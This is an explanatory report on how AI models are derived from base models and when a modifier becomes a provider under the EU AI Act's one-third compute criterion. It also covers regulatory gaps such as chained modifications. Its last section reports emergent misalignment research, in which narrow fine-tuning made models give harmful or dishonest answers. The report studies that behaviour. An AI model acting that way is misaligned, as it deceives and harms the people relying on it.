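# When an AI model legally counts as derived from another, and which obligations follow

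## Ways one AI model is made from another

A derived AI model is one built with the help of an earlier model, called the base model. This is very common because training a large model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one. Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish models for others to download, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users, made up of people and firms that compress, retrain or repackage other people's models.

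Under several bodies of law, a firm that adapts another firm's model may have to document its changes, credit the source, pass on licence terms or take responsibility for the risks of the resulting model. Whether any of these duties applies depends largely on technical facts, above all what the firm took from the base model and how much training it added.

### Weights and training compute

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with the user's input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training from scratch starts with random weights. The developer's software feeds text through the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned.

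Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model or continue training it from where the developer stopped. Developers of open-weight models let the public download the weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's outputs, so outsiders can build on the model only by using its outputs or a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications, that training takes. For most language models a short formula comes close:

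C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives the factor of six by counting the operations for each weight and token. The forward pass takes two, one to multiply the weight by an input and one to add the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes two to carry the error through the weight to the previous layer, and two more to work out how the weight should change. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token, a third as many as training.

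The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out the operations that grow with the length of text the model processes at once. This matters little when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers representing each token inside the network) is much larger than a twelfth of that text length. For a model 8,192 numbers wide that processes 8,000 tokens at a time, the missing part adds about 8%. At 128,000 tokens, it is larger than the formula's entire estimate. A short fine-tuning run on very long documents can therefore require more compute than 6 × P × D suggests.

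Regulators use the formula too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act's rules for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The annex accepts 6 × P × D for large dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A footnote defines "large" by comparing the text length with the number of parameters, whereas the 2020 paper compares it with the model's width. Any modern language model meets the footnote's definition, so the footnote gives no warning about long texts.

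The Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. In one of its examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Repeated data counts each time, so for a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, the Commission enters 10 trillion tokens.

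Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts only the active parameters when estimating these models' training compute, as is usual. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute more than thirtyfold.

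### The techniques

**Copying** reuses every weight and needs no training. It includes renaming a model, uploading it again and converting its file to another format. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists changes of file format among those that cannot substantially alter what a model does. It separately groups techniques that leave the model itself unchanged, such as better prompts, access to tools and different ways of sampling answers. A firm that adds a long set of instructions to somebody else's model and sells the result as a chatbot has made a product without altering the model.

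**Quantisation** stores a model's weights at lower precision, so each weight in the new file is a rounded version of an old one. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 35, which lets it run on much cheaper machines. The basic methods involve no training and use negligible compute compared with the original training run. Quantisation can still change the model's behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect any change to be for the worse. They say the same of pruning, which removes some of the weights.

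**Full fine-tuning** resumes training on a comparatively small set of examples and may change every weight. The examples can be questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The same formula applies, but D is small, so fine-tuning on example answers often takes well under 1% of the compute used in the original training. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per example because the model must first generate the attempts, at 2 × P per token.

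**Low-rank fine-tuning**, usually called LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the method as replacing each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while a B and A of rank 16 hold about 131,000 between them. According to the paper, a training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning, because it doesn't have to calculate a change for every entry of W, and the saving in memory is much greater.

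In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that even when the two methods perform similarly, their changes to the weight matrices can have very different mathematical structures. LoRA also lets developers publish the adapter alone. That file contains none of the base model's weights, but is useful only when loaded with them.

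**Continued pre-training** trains the base model further on its original task, predicting the next token in ordinary text, usually to add a language or a field of knowledge. It starts from the base weights and can change all of them. There is no inherent limit on how much compute it can use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built its model Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 through continued pre-training on code followed by reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that, according to a Cursor executive, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute to modify the model as Moonshot AI had used to train the original. The figure comes from Cursor itself, which gave it after users had found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.

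**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into one file. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), a study of how well ancestry predicts performance, defines a merged model as an average of its parents' parameters, whereas a fine-tuned model has a single parent and is trained further. The average can be weighted. *Witness Overlap* (2026) merged pairs of models with a common ancestor in proportions of 50 to 50 and 25 to 75. One of its two methods interpolates along an arc between the parents' weights. The other drops the smaller changes, resolves sign conflicts, and then adds the remaining changes. Merging reuses weights from every parent and requires no training, only a few operations per parameter.

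**Distillation** trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers, from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, or from values inside the teacher's network. Anybody with access to the teacher can get its written answers. A student that starts from random weights takes none of its weights from the teacher. Developers often start from an existing model instead, and the student then gets its starting weights from one model and part of its behaviour from another. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* calculates the total compute by adding 6 × P × D for training the student to 2 × P × D for running the teacher over the same tokens, where P is the size of the respective model and D is the number of tokens. When the teacher is much larger than the student, running it can take more compute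 than training the student.

### Derivation, legal novelty and duties

Discussions of these techniques often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether one model derives from another is a question of fact about how somebody made it, and public records are a poor guide to the answer. Developers on Hugging Face can name a base model in a field of the model's description, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent. Where records are missing, an investigator has to look for traces, known as fingerprints, in the suspect model itself.

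Whether an altered model is legally new depends on a line that a legislator, regulator or licensor has drawn for some purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that no objective point exists at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's reading of the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original provider never produces a new model, while the same training by an outsider may do so if it is large enough (the Commission's indicative figure is more than a third of the original training compute). The two resulting files could be identical, and both would derive from the base model, but only the outsider's could count as new.

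Answering the other two questions does not settle who owes which duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and new training data, not the whole model. The original developer can have duties at the same time. Licences complicate matters further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the stated licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require later versions to stay under the same terms). Putting a permissive label on a derived model does not release anyone from the base model's terms.

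The rules come from three sources. Regulation, such as the EU AI Act, binds everyone who falls within its definitions, whatever they have agreed privately. A licence contract binds those who accept the developer's terms. Copyright, if it protects model weights at all, gives the owner rights even against people who never agreed to anything. The same modification can fall under all three, but a definition from one does not carry over to the others. The European Commission says its guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not legally binding.

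### One base model and four cases

Suppose a developer trains a dense base model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. Training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP by the formula. Other firms then build four models on the base model.

| Case | What the modifier does | Base weights reused? | Training compute added | Share of the base model's compute |
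|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion tokens | Yes | 4.2 x 10^20 FLOP | 0.007% |
| B | Continues pre-training on 6 trillion tokens | Yes, as the starting point | 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP | 40% |
| C | Trains a freshly initialised student of 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of the base model's outputs | No | 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP | 2.3% |
| D | Merges A with another fine-tune of the same base model, without further training | Yes, through both parents | None | 0% |

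Case A is typical. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning would reduce its compute to a little over 2.8 x 10^20 FLOP. Case B is a very large modification by ordinary standards, though proportionally much smaller than the one Cursor describes.

The figure for Case C covers only the student's training. Generating the 3 trillion tokens with the base model took another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP (2 × 70 billion operations per token), three times as much as the training. Whether to include this depends on the purpose of the count. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts the compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. To assess whether a model belongs in the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk, it uses a broader, cumulative measure. This includes the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer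 discarded, but excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Case D adds no training, but the merged model depends on a shared base model trained with 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's cumulative measure includes the compute that went into the merged weights, but its annex does not cover parents that share a base model. Counting the base model once gives about 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP for Case D, while counting it for each parent gives about 1.3 x 10^25, even though it was trained only once.

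## When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on providers. A provider develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. This is easy to apply to a firm that trains a model from scratch, but harder to apply to one that downloads another company's model, trains it further and sells the result under a new name, because the definition leaves open whether the second firm has developed a model or only used one.

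No article of the Act sets out when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new model. The closest the Act comes is recital 97, part of the preamble, which states that such models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The law firm Orrick points out the same gap in a note to clients, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Hacker, writing in *Computer Law & Security Review*, calls the legal implications "highly uncertain" for the many firms that customise these models in finance, education, medicine and engineering.

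The working answer comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### The one-third criterion

The European Commission's starting position is that most modifications should not make the modifier a provider. It draws on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product can count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type. Someone who modifies an AI model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

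Few modifiers could apply that test with any confidence, so the Commission adds an indicative criterion that they can calculate. A modifier counts as a provider if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where C is training compute. The invented base model from the previous section took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the line lies at 2.1 × 10^24. Case A, which fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, stays below the line by a factor of 5,000. Case B, which continues pre-training on 6 trillion tokens, adds 40% of the original compute and crosses it.

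When the modifier and the original developer both train all the weights of the same dense model, the 6 × P in the compute formula cancels out, so only the training token counts matter. For the invented model, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because it wanted to treat models equally whatever their size. Training a model of 70 billion parameters takes ten times as much compute as training one of 7 billion on the same documents. A fixed threshold could therefore make the larger model's modifier a provider but not the smaller model's, although both did the same thing. The Commission also argues that the lower threshold for small models should not discourage people from modifying them, since training them takes less compute per token.

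The threshold still depends on how many tokens the original developer trained the model on. The Commission's annex includes a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens and a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could train the first on up to 12 trillion more tokens before reaching the one-third threshold, but the second on only 4 trillion more. A model trained on more tokens may take more training to change, but the Commission does not make that argument.

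The European Commission's reasons for expecting a significant change at this level correspond to the duties a new provider would take on. A change in the model's properties may matter to authorities and firms that build products on the model, which justifies asking for documentation. A modification this large probably used a lot of data, which justifies a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk.

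These reasons support having a threshold, but they would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The argument about data also fits continued pre-training better than reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute on the model's own attempts while taking in little outside text. The next section discusses a more basic objection, that compute may be a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

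Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, a modifier below it could in principle still become a provider by changing the model significantly, and one above it could argue that nothing significant had changed. The European Commission is less careful in its *General FAQ*, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates these with modifications above one-third. A firm whose small fine-tune had transformed a model could cite the FAQ to argue that it is not a provider, but the guidelines give that argument less support.

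A reduction in generality can also be significant. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and concludes that it is not a general-purpose model. A modifier that narrowed the hypothetical base model to that extent would have changed its generality about as much as possible, but would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, because the resulting model would no longer be one.

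The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as primarily forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2 may already meet it. If the Cursor executive's figure is right, the modification used nine times the threshold amount of training compute.

### When nobody will say how much compute the original took

A modifier must know how much compute the original model used to calculate a third of it, but developers often don't disclose the figure, and the Act does not require them to share it with modifiers. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities covers computational resources, while the separate documentation for firms that build on the model covers its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data.

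If the modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

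| What the modifier knows about the invented base model | Threshold | Tokens of further training needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Its training compute, known or estimated | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, but the Commission has designated it a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9 trillion |

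A modifier that does not know how much compute was used to train the ordinary model becomes a provider after training it on 79 billion tokens, 1/63 of the number for a modifier that does know. Case A would still fall below this threshold. But a firm that trained the model on 100 billion tokens of Finnish, adding only 0.7% of the original compute, would become a provider if it did not know the developer's compute figure, but not if it did.

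The last row is stranger still, because a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute may put a hundred times as much compute into a systemic-risk model as into an ordinary one before the criterion makes it a provider. In the designated case, the modifier gains from not knowing, since the true third would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the substitute threshold. For most systemic-risk models, not knowing is again a disadvantage. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP has a true threshold of 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times the substitute.

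How often this matters depends on what counts as being unable to estimate the original model's training compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so the only unknown is the number of training tokens, and a rough lower limit would often be enough. The firm adding 100 billion tokens of Finnish only needs to show that the original developer used more than 300 billion, which hardly anyone would doubt for a modern model with 70 billion parameters. That should count as an estimate, though the Commission does not address the point. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers usually knows neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens.

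### Who counts as a modifier

The criterion applies only to downstream actors that are distinct from the original provider and do not act on its behalf. Under the European Commission's approach, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Everything the original provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, regardless of how much compute it uses.

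The European Commission (2025) consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines that April and May. According to Orrick's comparison, a provider's changes to its own model could create a new model under the draft, but never do under the final guidelines. The Commission had taken the view in an earlier set of questions and answers that different stages of a model's development are not different models.

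In a later FAQ, the European Commission says that developers often make small changes to models after release, and sometimes do larger rounds of training and market the result under a new name. The Commission could not find a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes. To give providers legal certainty, it treats every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model "for now". A product announced as a new model may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier one, and outsiders may need unpublished training details to determine whether it is.

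Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission accepts that this transitional period may cover a release happening now. Modifiers do not seem to get the same delay. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) observes that the Commission appears to avoid expressly calling a significantly modified model "new", but concludes that the rules should apply from 2 August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes an older model. It expects questions about how this will work in practice.

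Suppose the base model went on sale in early 2025. If its developer trained it on another 6 trillion tokens in 2026, the developer would have until August 2027 to comply. If the modifier in Case B did the same training in the same month, it would have to comply on the day it placed the modified model on the market.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an application programming interface (API), it is less obvious who the modifier is. The customer uploads examples, the developer's computers carry out the training, and the developer usually keeps the resulting weights and lets the customer use them remotely. The European Commission says in a footnote that the modifier should be identified case by case, and that control over the weights "may be" an important factor. The developer usually has that control, which suggests that it is the modifier and that the fine-tuned version stays within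 the original model's lifecycle. If the customer counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion applies, probably with one of the substitute thresholds.

Under the Act, a firm that commissions a model from another firm and places it on the market under its own name is the provider, so control of the weights cannot settle every case. The European Commission says that contracts can help show under whose authority the training took place. A modifier would still be subject to the criterion if it hired a contractor to do the training, and a contractor working for the original developer would not become a provider however much compute it used.

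### What goes into the count

The one-third criterion uses the Commission's two measures of compute described in the previous section. A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model counts only the compute that contributes directly to changes in the parameters, while a modifier of a systemic-risk model counts cumulative compute.

The European Commission excludes several kinds of compute from even the cumulative measure. It leaves out tests of the finished model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, because these do not improve the model. It also leaves out experiments that help only through what researchers learn from them, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Compute used to generate publicly accessible training data or to train a teacher model does not count either. Every counted operation has the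 same weight, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

It is unclear how the narrower measure applies to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts (2 × P operations per token) and then trains on them (6 × P). The training clearly contributes directly to changes in the parameters. Generating the attempts is necessary for those changes, but the Commission discusses such generated data only under the cumulative measure. If a modifier trained the hypothetical base model on 4 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts, training alone would use 27% of the original compute, and training and generation together would use 36%. Whether the modifier is a provider would then depend on whether generating the attempts counts as contributing "directly".

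The Commission also accepts any method of estimation with an error of no more than 30%. In Case B the errors largely cancel if both firms apply the same formula to the same weights, because the ratio is then 6 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. They may not cancel if the original developer worked from chip-hours and the modifier from the formula. If each figure is out by up to 30%, a reported share of 40% could correspond to a true share anywhere from 22% to 74%. For any reported share between about 18% and 62%, the true share could then be above or below the threshold, and the Commission has not set out how to decide such cases.

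Merged models are harder to assess. Case D combines the model from Case A with a second fine-tune of the same base model, without further training. The European Commission addresses merged weights only under the cumulative measure, which includes the compute used to produce them, as well as the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from. That rule cannot apply unchanged to the one-third criterion, because it would count the original model's compute as part of every modification, and every fine-tune would then exceed 100% of that compute.

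The share in Case D still depends on which training operations count. If only the merging firm's own operations count, the share is practically zero, and no merge could meet the criterion. If the second parent's training after the shared base model counts, the share would be 0.007% for a fine-tune the size of Case A, but 40% for a merge with the model from Case B, which is above the threshold. If the second parent's entire training history counts, including the shared base model, the share is about 100%, and nearly every merge of two similar models makes someone a provider.

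The middle reading seems the most sensible because it counts what the merge added without double-counting. The Commission has not yet adopted any reading. Until it does, anyone merging large models has to rely on the vaguer question of whether the merge produced a significant change.

### Passing 10^25 without passing a third

Cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the base model, so a modified model can enter the systemic-risk class even if the base model was outside it. In Case B, the base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification added 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 8.8 × 10^24. If the modifier had instead added slightly more than 3.7 × 10^24, by training on about 8.8 trillion tokens, the total would have passed 10^25, the threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Given the error margin, a model with a reported total of 8.8 × 10^24 could also be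 over the threshold, since its true total could be more than 1.1 × 10^25.

The two thresholds work together reasonably well for a single modifier of this base model. A modifier that adds less than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP is not a provider. One that adds between 2.1 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is an ordinary provider, and one that adds more is presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model.

When several firms modify the model in turn, its total compute can pass 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming its provider. Suppose one firm trains it on another 4.5 trillion tokens, which adds 1.89 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the original compute, and publishes the result. A second firm downloads that version and does the same. The Commission does not specify whether "the original model" for the second firm is the first developer's model or the version it downloaded, but the second firm stays below a third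 either way. The final model's total is just over 10^25 FLOP. Under the criterion, neither firm is its provider, and the original developer's own model remains at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer had carried out both rounds itself, it would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total would pass 10^25 FLOP.

If each firm measures its share against the version it downloaded, firms can keep modifying a model indefinitely without any of them meeting the criterion. After nine firms had each added 30%, the model would have more than ten times the base model's training compute. The lifecycle rule combines everything an original provider does, but the Commission's guidelines have no equivalent rule for adding up the changes a single modifier makes in instalments.

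If the base model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a single modifier can bring the total above 10^25 by adding less than a third of the original compute. For example, a fine-tune of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the original compute, would bring a base model of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.01 × 10^25.

In such cases, the Commission could still apply its underlying test and treat the last modifier as a provider because the systemic risk had changed significantly. It would then have to show that the last step caused that change, which is difficult when every step is small. The 3% fine-tune would probably change the risk very little, and if so, the presumption at 10^25 looks like the weaker part of the scheme.

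### How firm the line is

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the one-third criterion because the figure is not in the Act. The European Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it alone enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, with powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A modifier that disagrees with the criterion would have to risk these measures to test it.

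An early test of these rules seems unlikely. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, and has said that its approach to modifiers may change as technology and the market develop. There is no sign of a revised edition so far, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Those dates are probably mistakes. The Commission gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, and in late August 2026 the Swedish version of its download page still offered the guidelines with an introduction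 that referred to August 2025 as a future date. The content that Mayer Brown describes, including the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, also matches the 2025 text.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026. None of the changes that Mayer Brown lists concerns the modification of general-purpose models. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and relief for medium-sized companies.

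## Whether compute or behaviour shows that a model has changed

The one-third criterion rests on two assumptions, that a lot of extra training changes a model a lot and that a little changes it only a little. The first is plausible for most large training runs, but several experiments contradict the second.

### The case for counting compute

The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the best available metric for legal certainty. The AI Office wanted a criterion that firms could easily check, because many small firms will have to work out whether they are providers. It considered benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, too immature for this purpose.

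Before training starts, a modifier can easily calculate how much compute it will use. Anyone with the same figures will also reach roughly the same answer, whereas people testing the same model may disagree about which tests matter.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators have no independent technical way to verify that developers report their training compute accurately or disclose all their training runs. Compute figures are therefore open to dispute unless both sides accept the inputs behind them.

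The AI Office's draft used a fixed threshold of a third of 10^22 FLOP. The final threshold for the invented base model is more than 600 times as high, but the AI Office justified both in much the same way, on the grounds that a larger modification should change the model significantly. It offered no measurements of behaviour to support its figure, and its annex lists only the training compute of four small models.

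### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre starts from behaviour rather than compute. The Centre published it in October 2025, three months after the guidelines, but the expert group behind the study had worked with the AI Office since 2024 and had informed the guidelines. The study proposes two ways to compare an altered model with the original.

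One is to compare their capability profiles. An evaluator tests each model on tasks of increasing difficulty, estimates its level in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

Suppose the original model's levels are 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and the altered model's are 3.0, 2.9, 4.6 and 3.3. The distance between them is 0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference (0.6 here) because it includes every domain. The sum also accumulates over successive alterations, as long as later ones don't reverse earlier ones. That would help with the chains of modifications described in the previous section, since a regulator could compare the last model with the first.

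The other is to compare the models' answers to individual questions. For this the study uses Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a metric from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It uses multiple-choice questions and corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

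A is the observed agreement. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, then averages the result over all questions. E is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally likely to be right. If every question has k options, and p1 and p2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct one, then

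E = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models would, and a negative value means that they agree less. A value of 1 means that both models always put all their probability on the same option.

Suppose a model and a fine-tuned version of it each answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty, and each gets 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If light fine-tuning corrects two answers and makes two others wrong, observed agreement is 0.96 and CAPA is 0.88. If heavier fine-tuning changes 24 answers, observed agreement is 0.76 and CAPA is 0.31. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing scores alone would show no change.

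CAPA can give a score of 0 when a model is compared with an exact copy of itself. This happens, for example, if the model gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of the other three on every question, because the observed agreement (A) and the agreement expected by chance (E) are then both 0.52. A legal rule that treated every model below some fixed CAPA value as new could therefore count an untouched copy as new. A regulator could avoid this by first measuring how the original scores against itself. It could also count only each model's top answer, but Goel and colleagues found that this version predicts less about how models behave in use.

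Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines by the wide range of tasks they can perform. CAPA is better suited to detecting changes in a particular field, because it depends heavily on the choice of questions and covering the whole range would take an impractically large set. The two measures can also give different results. An altered model might answer exactly like the original up to a certain difficulty and much better on harder questions, which would raise its capability level while changing few individual answers.

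The study sets no threshold for either measure. The researchers consider the threshold a policy choice, and they lacked data on how many altered models each possible value would classify as new. They also see no objective place to draw the line, because changes to software vary by degree. The AI Act's concept of substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems, doesn't supply a threshold either, because it refers to a system's intended purpose and general-purpose models have none.

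### Predicting change from the modification

Testing every altered model takes work, so the study also considers proxies that take less. These include the money or compute used for the alteration, the amount and variety of the data, and the strength of the alteration, for example how many parameters changed. Each can be an absolute figure or, like the one-third criterion, relative to the original model.

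Compute is a poor proxy for how much a model has changed when the techniques differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues find that it does not apply to quantisation at all, although rounding the weights can change a model's behaviour. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can produce different changes. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one.

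They therefore propose studying one common technique at a time:

1. Choose the metrics that describe the alteration.
2. Design experiments that vary those metrics systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each altered model's capability profile has moved from the original.
5. If the metrics predict that distance well enough, convert the threshold for capability profiles into a threshold for the metrics.

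One proposed test for quantisation is to round the weights of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and check whether the number of bits predicts the change in behaviour. Deriving a compute threshold from behaviour requires a regulator to have already decided how much behavioural change is too much. The European Commission has set a threshold for compute but no numerical threshold for behaviour.

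A good proxy would predict average changes, but according to the study, it is doubtful that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment.

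*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Llama-3.3-70B has about as many parameters as the invented base model. If the training data came to 10 million tokens, a high estimate for such a narrow set, the fine-tuning took at most about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A third of the invented model's training compute is 500,000 times that amount. Even the AI Office's much lower draft threshold is about 800 times the fine-tuning compute.

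More compute doesn't reliably produce a larger effect, either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 64 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Raising the rank adds many trainable parameters but little compute, because most of the operations involve the original weights. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 15.8% of coherent prose answers were misaligned at the lowest rank and 3.1% at the highest. The share of answers written in prose also fell, from about 80% to 12%, so the larger adapters changed the model considerably in another way.

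The low-rank adapters had almost no such effect on the 14-billion-parameter model. But if developers had trained both models on the same number of tokens, the one-third criterion would treat the two modifications alike.

The original model's properties may be more informative. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varies widely between questions. The original model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing a question) helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. A regulator could perhaps build a better proxy from these activations, but calculating it would require access to them, which customers who fine-tune closed models usually don't have.

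These experiments show that measuring compute can miss large changes in behaviour. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose data likely to cause misalignment, which most firms would try to avoid. The changes also may not matter under the AI Act. The AI Office assumed in 2025 that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. A model of this size that gives bad advice doesn't disprove that, since the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

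Capability profiles might also miss emergent misalignment, because a model can become more likely to deceive while keeping its knowledge and reasoning. This is a change in its propensities, or what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave that for future work.

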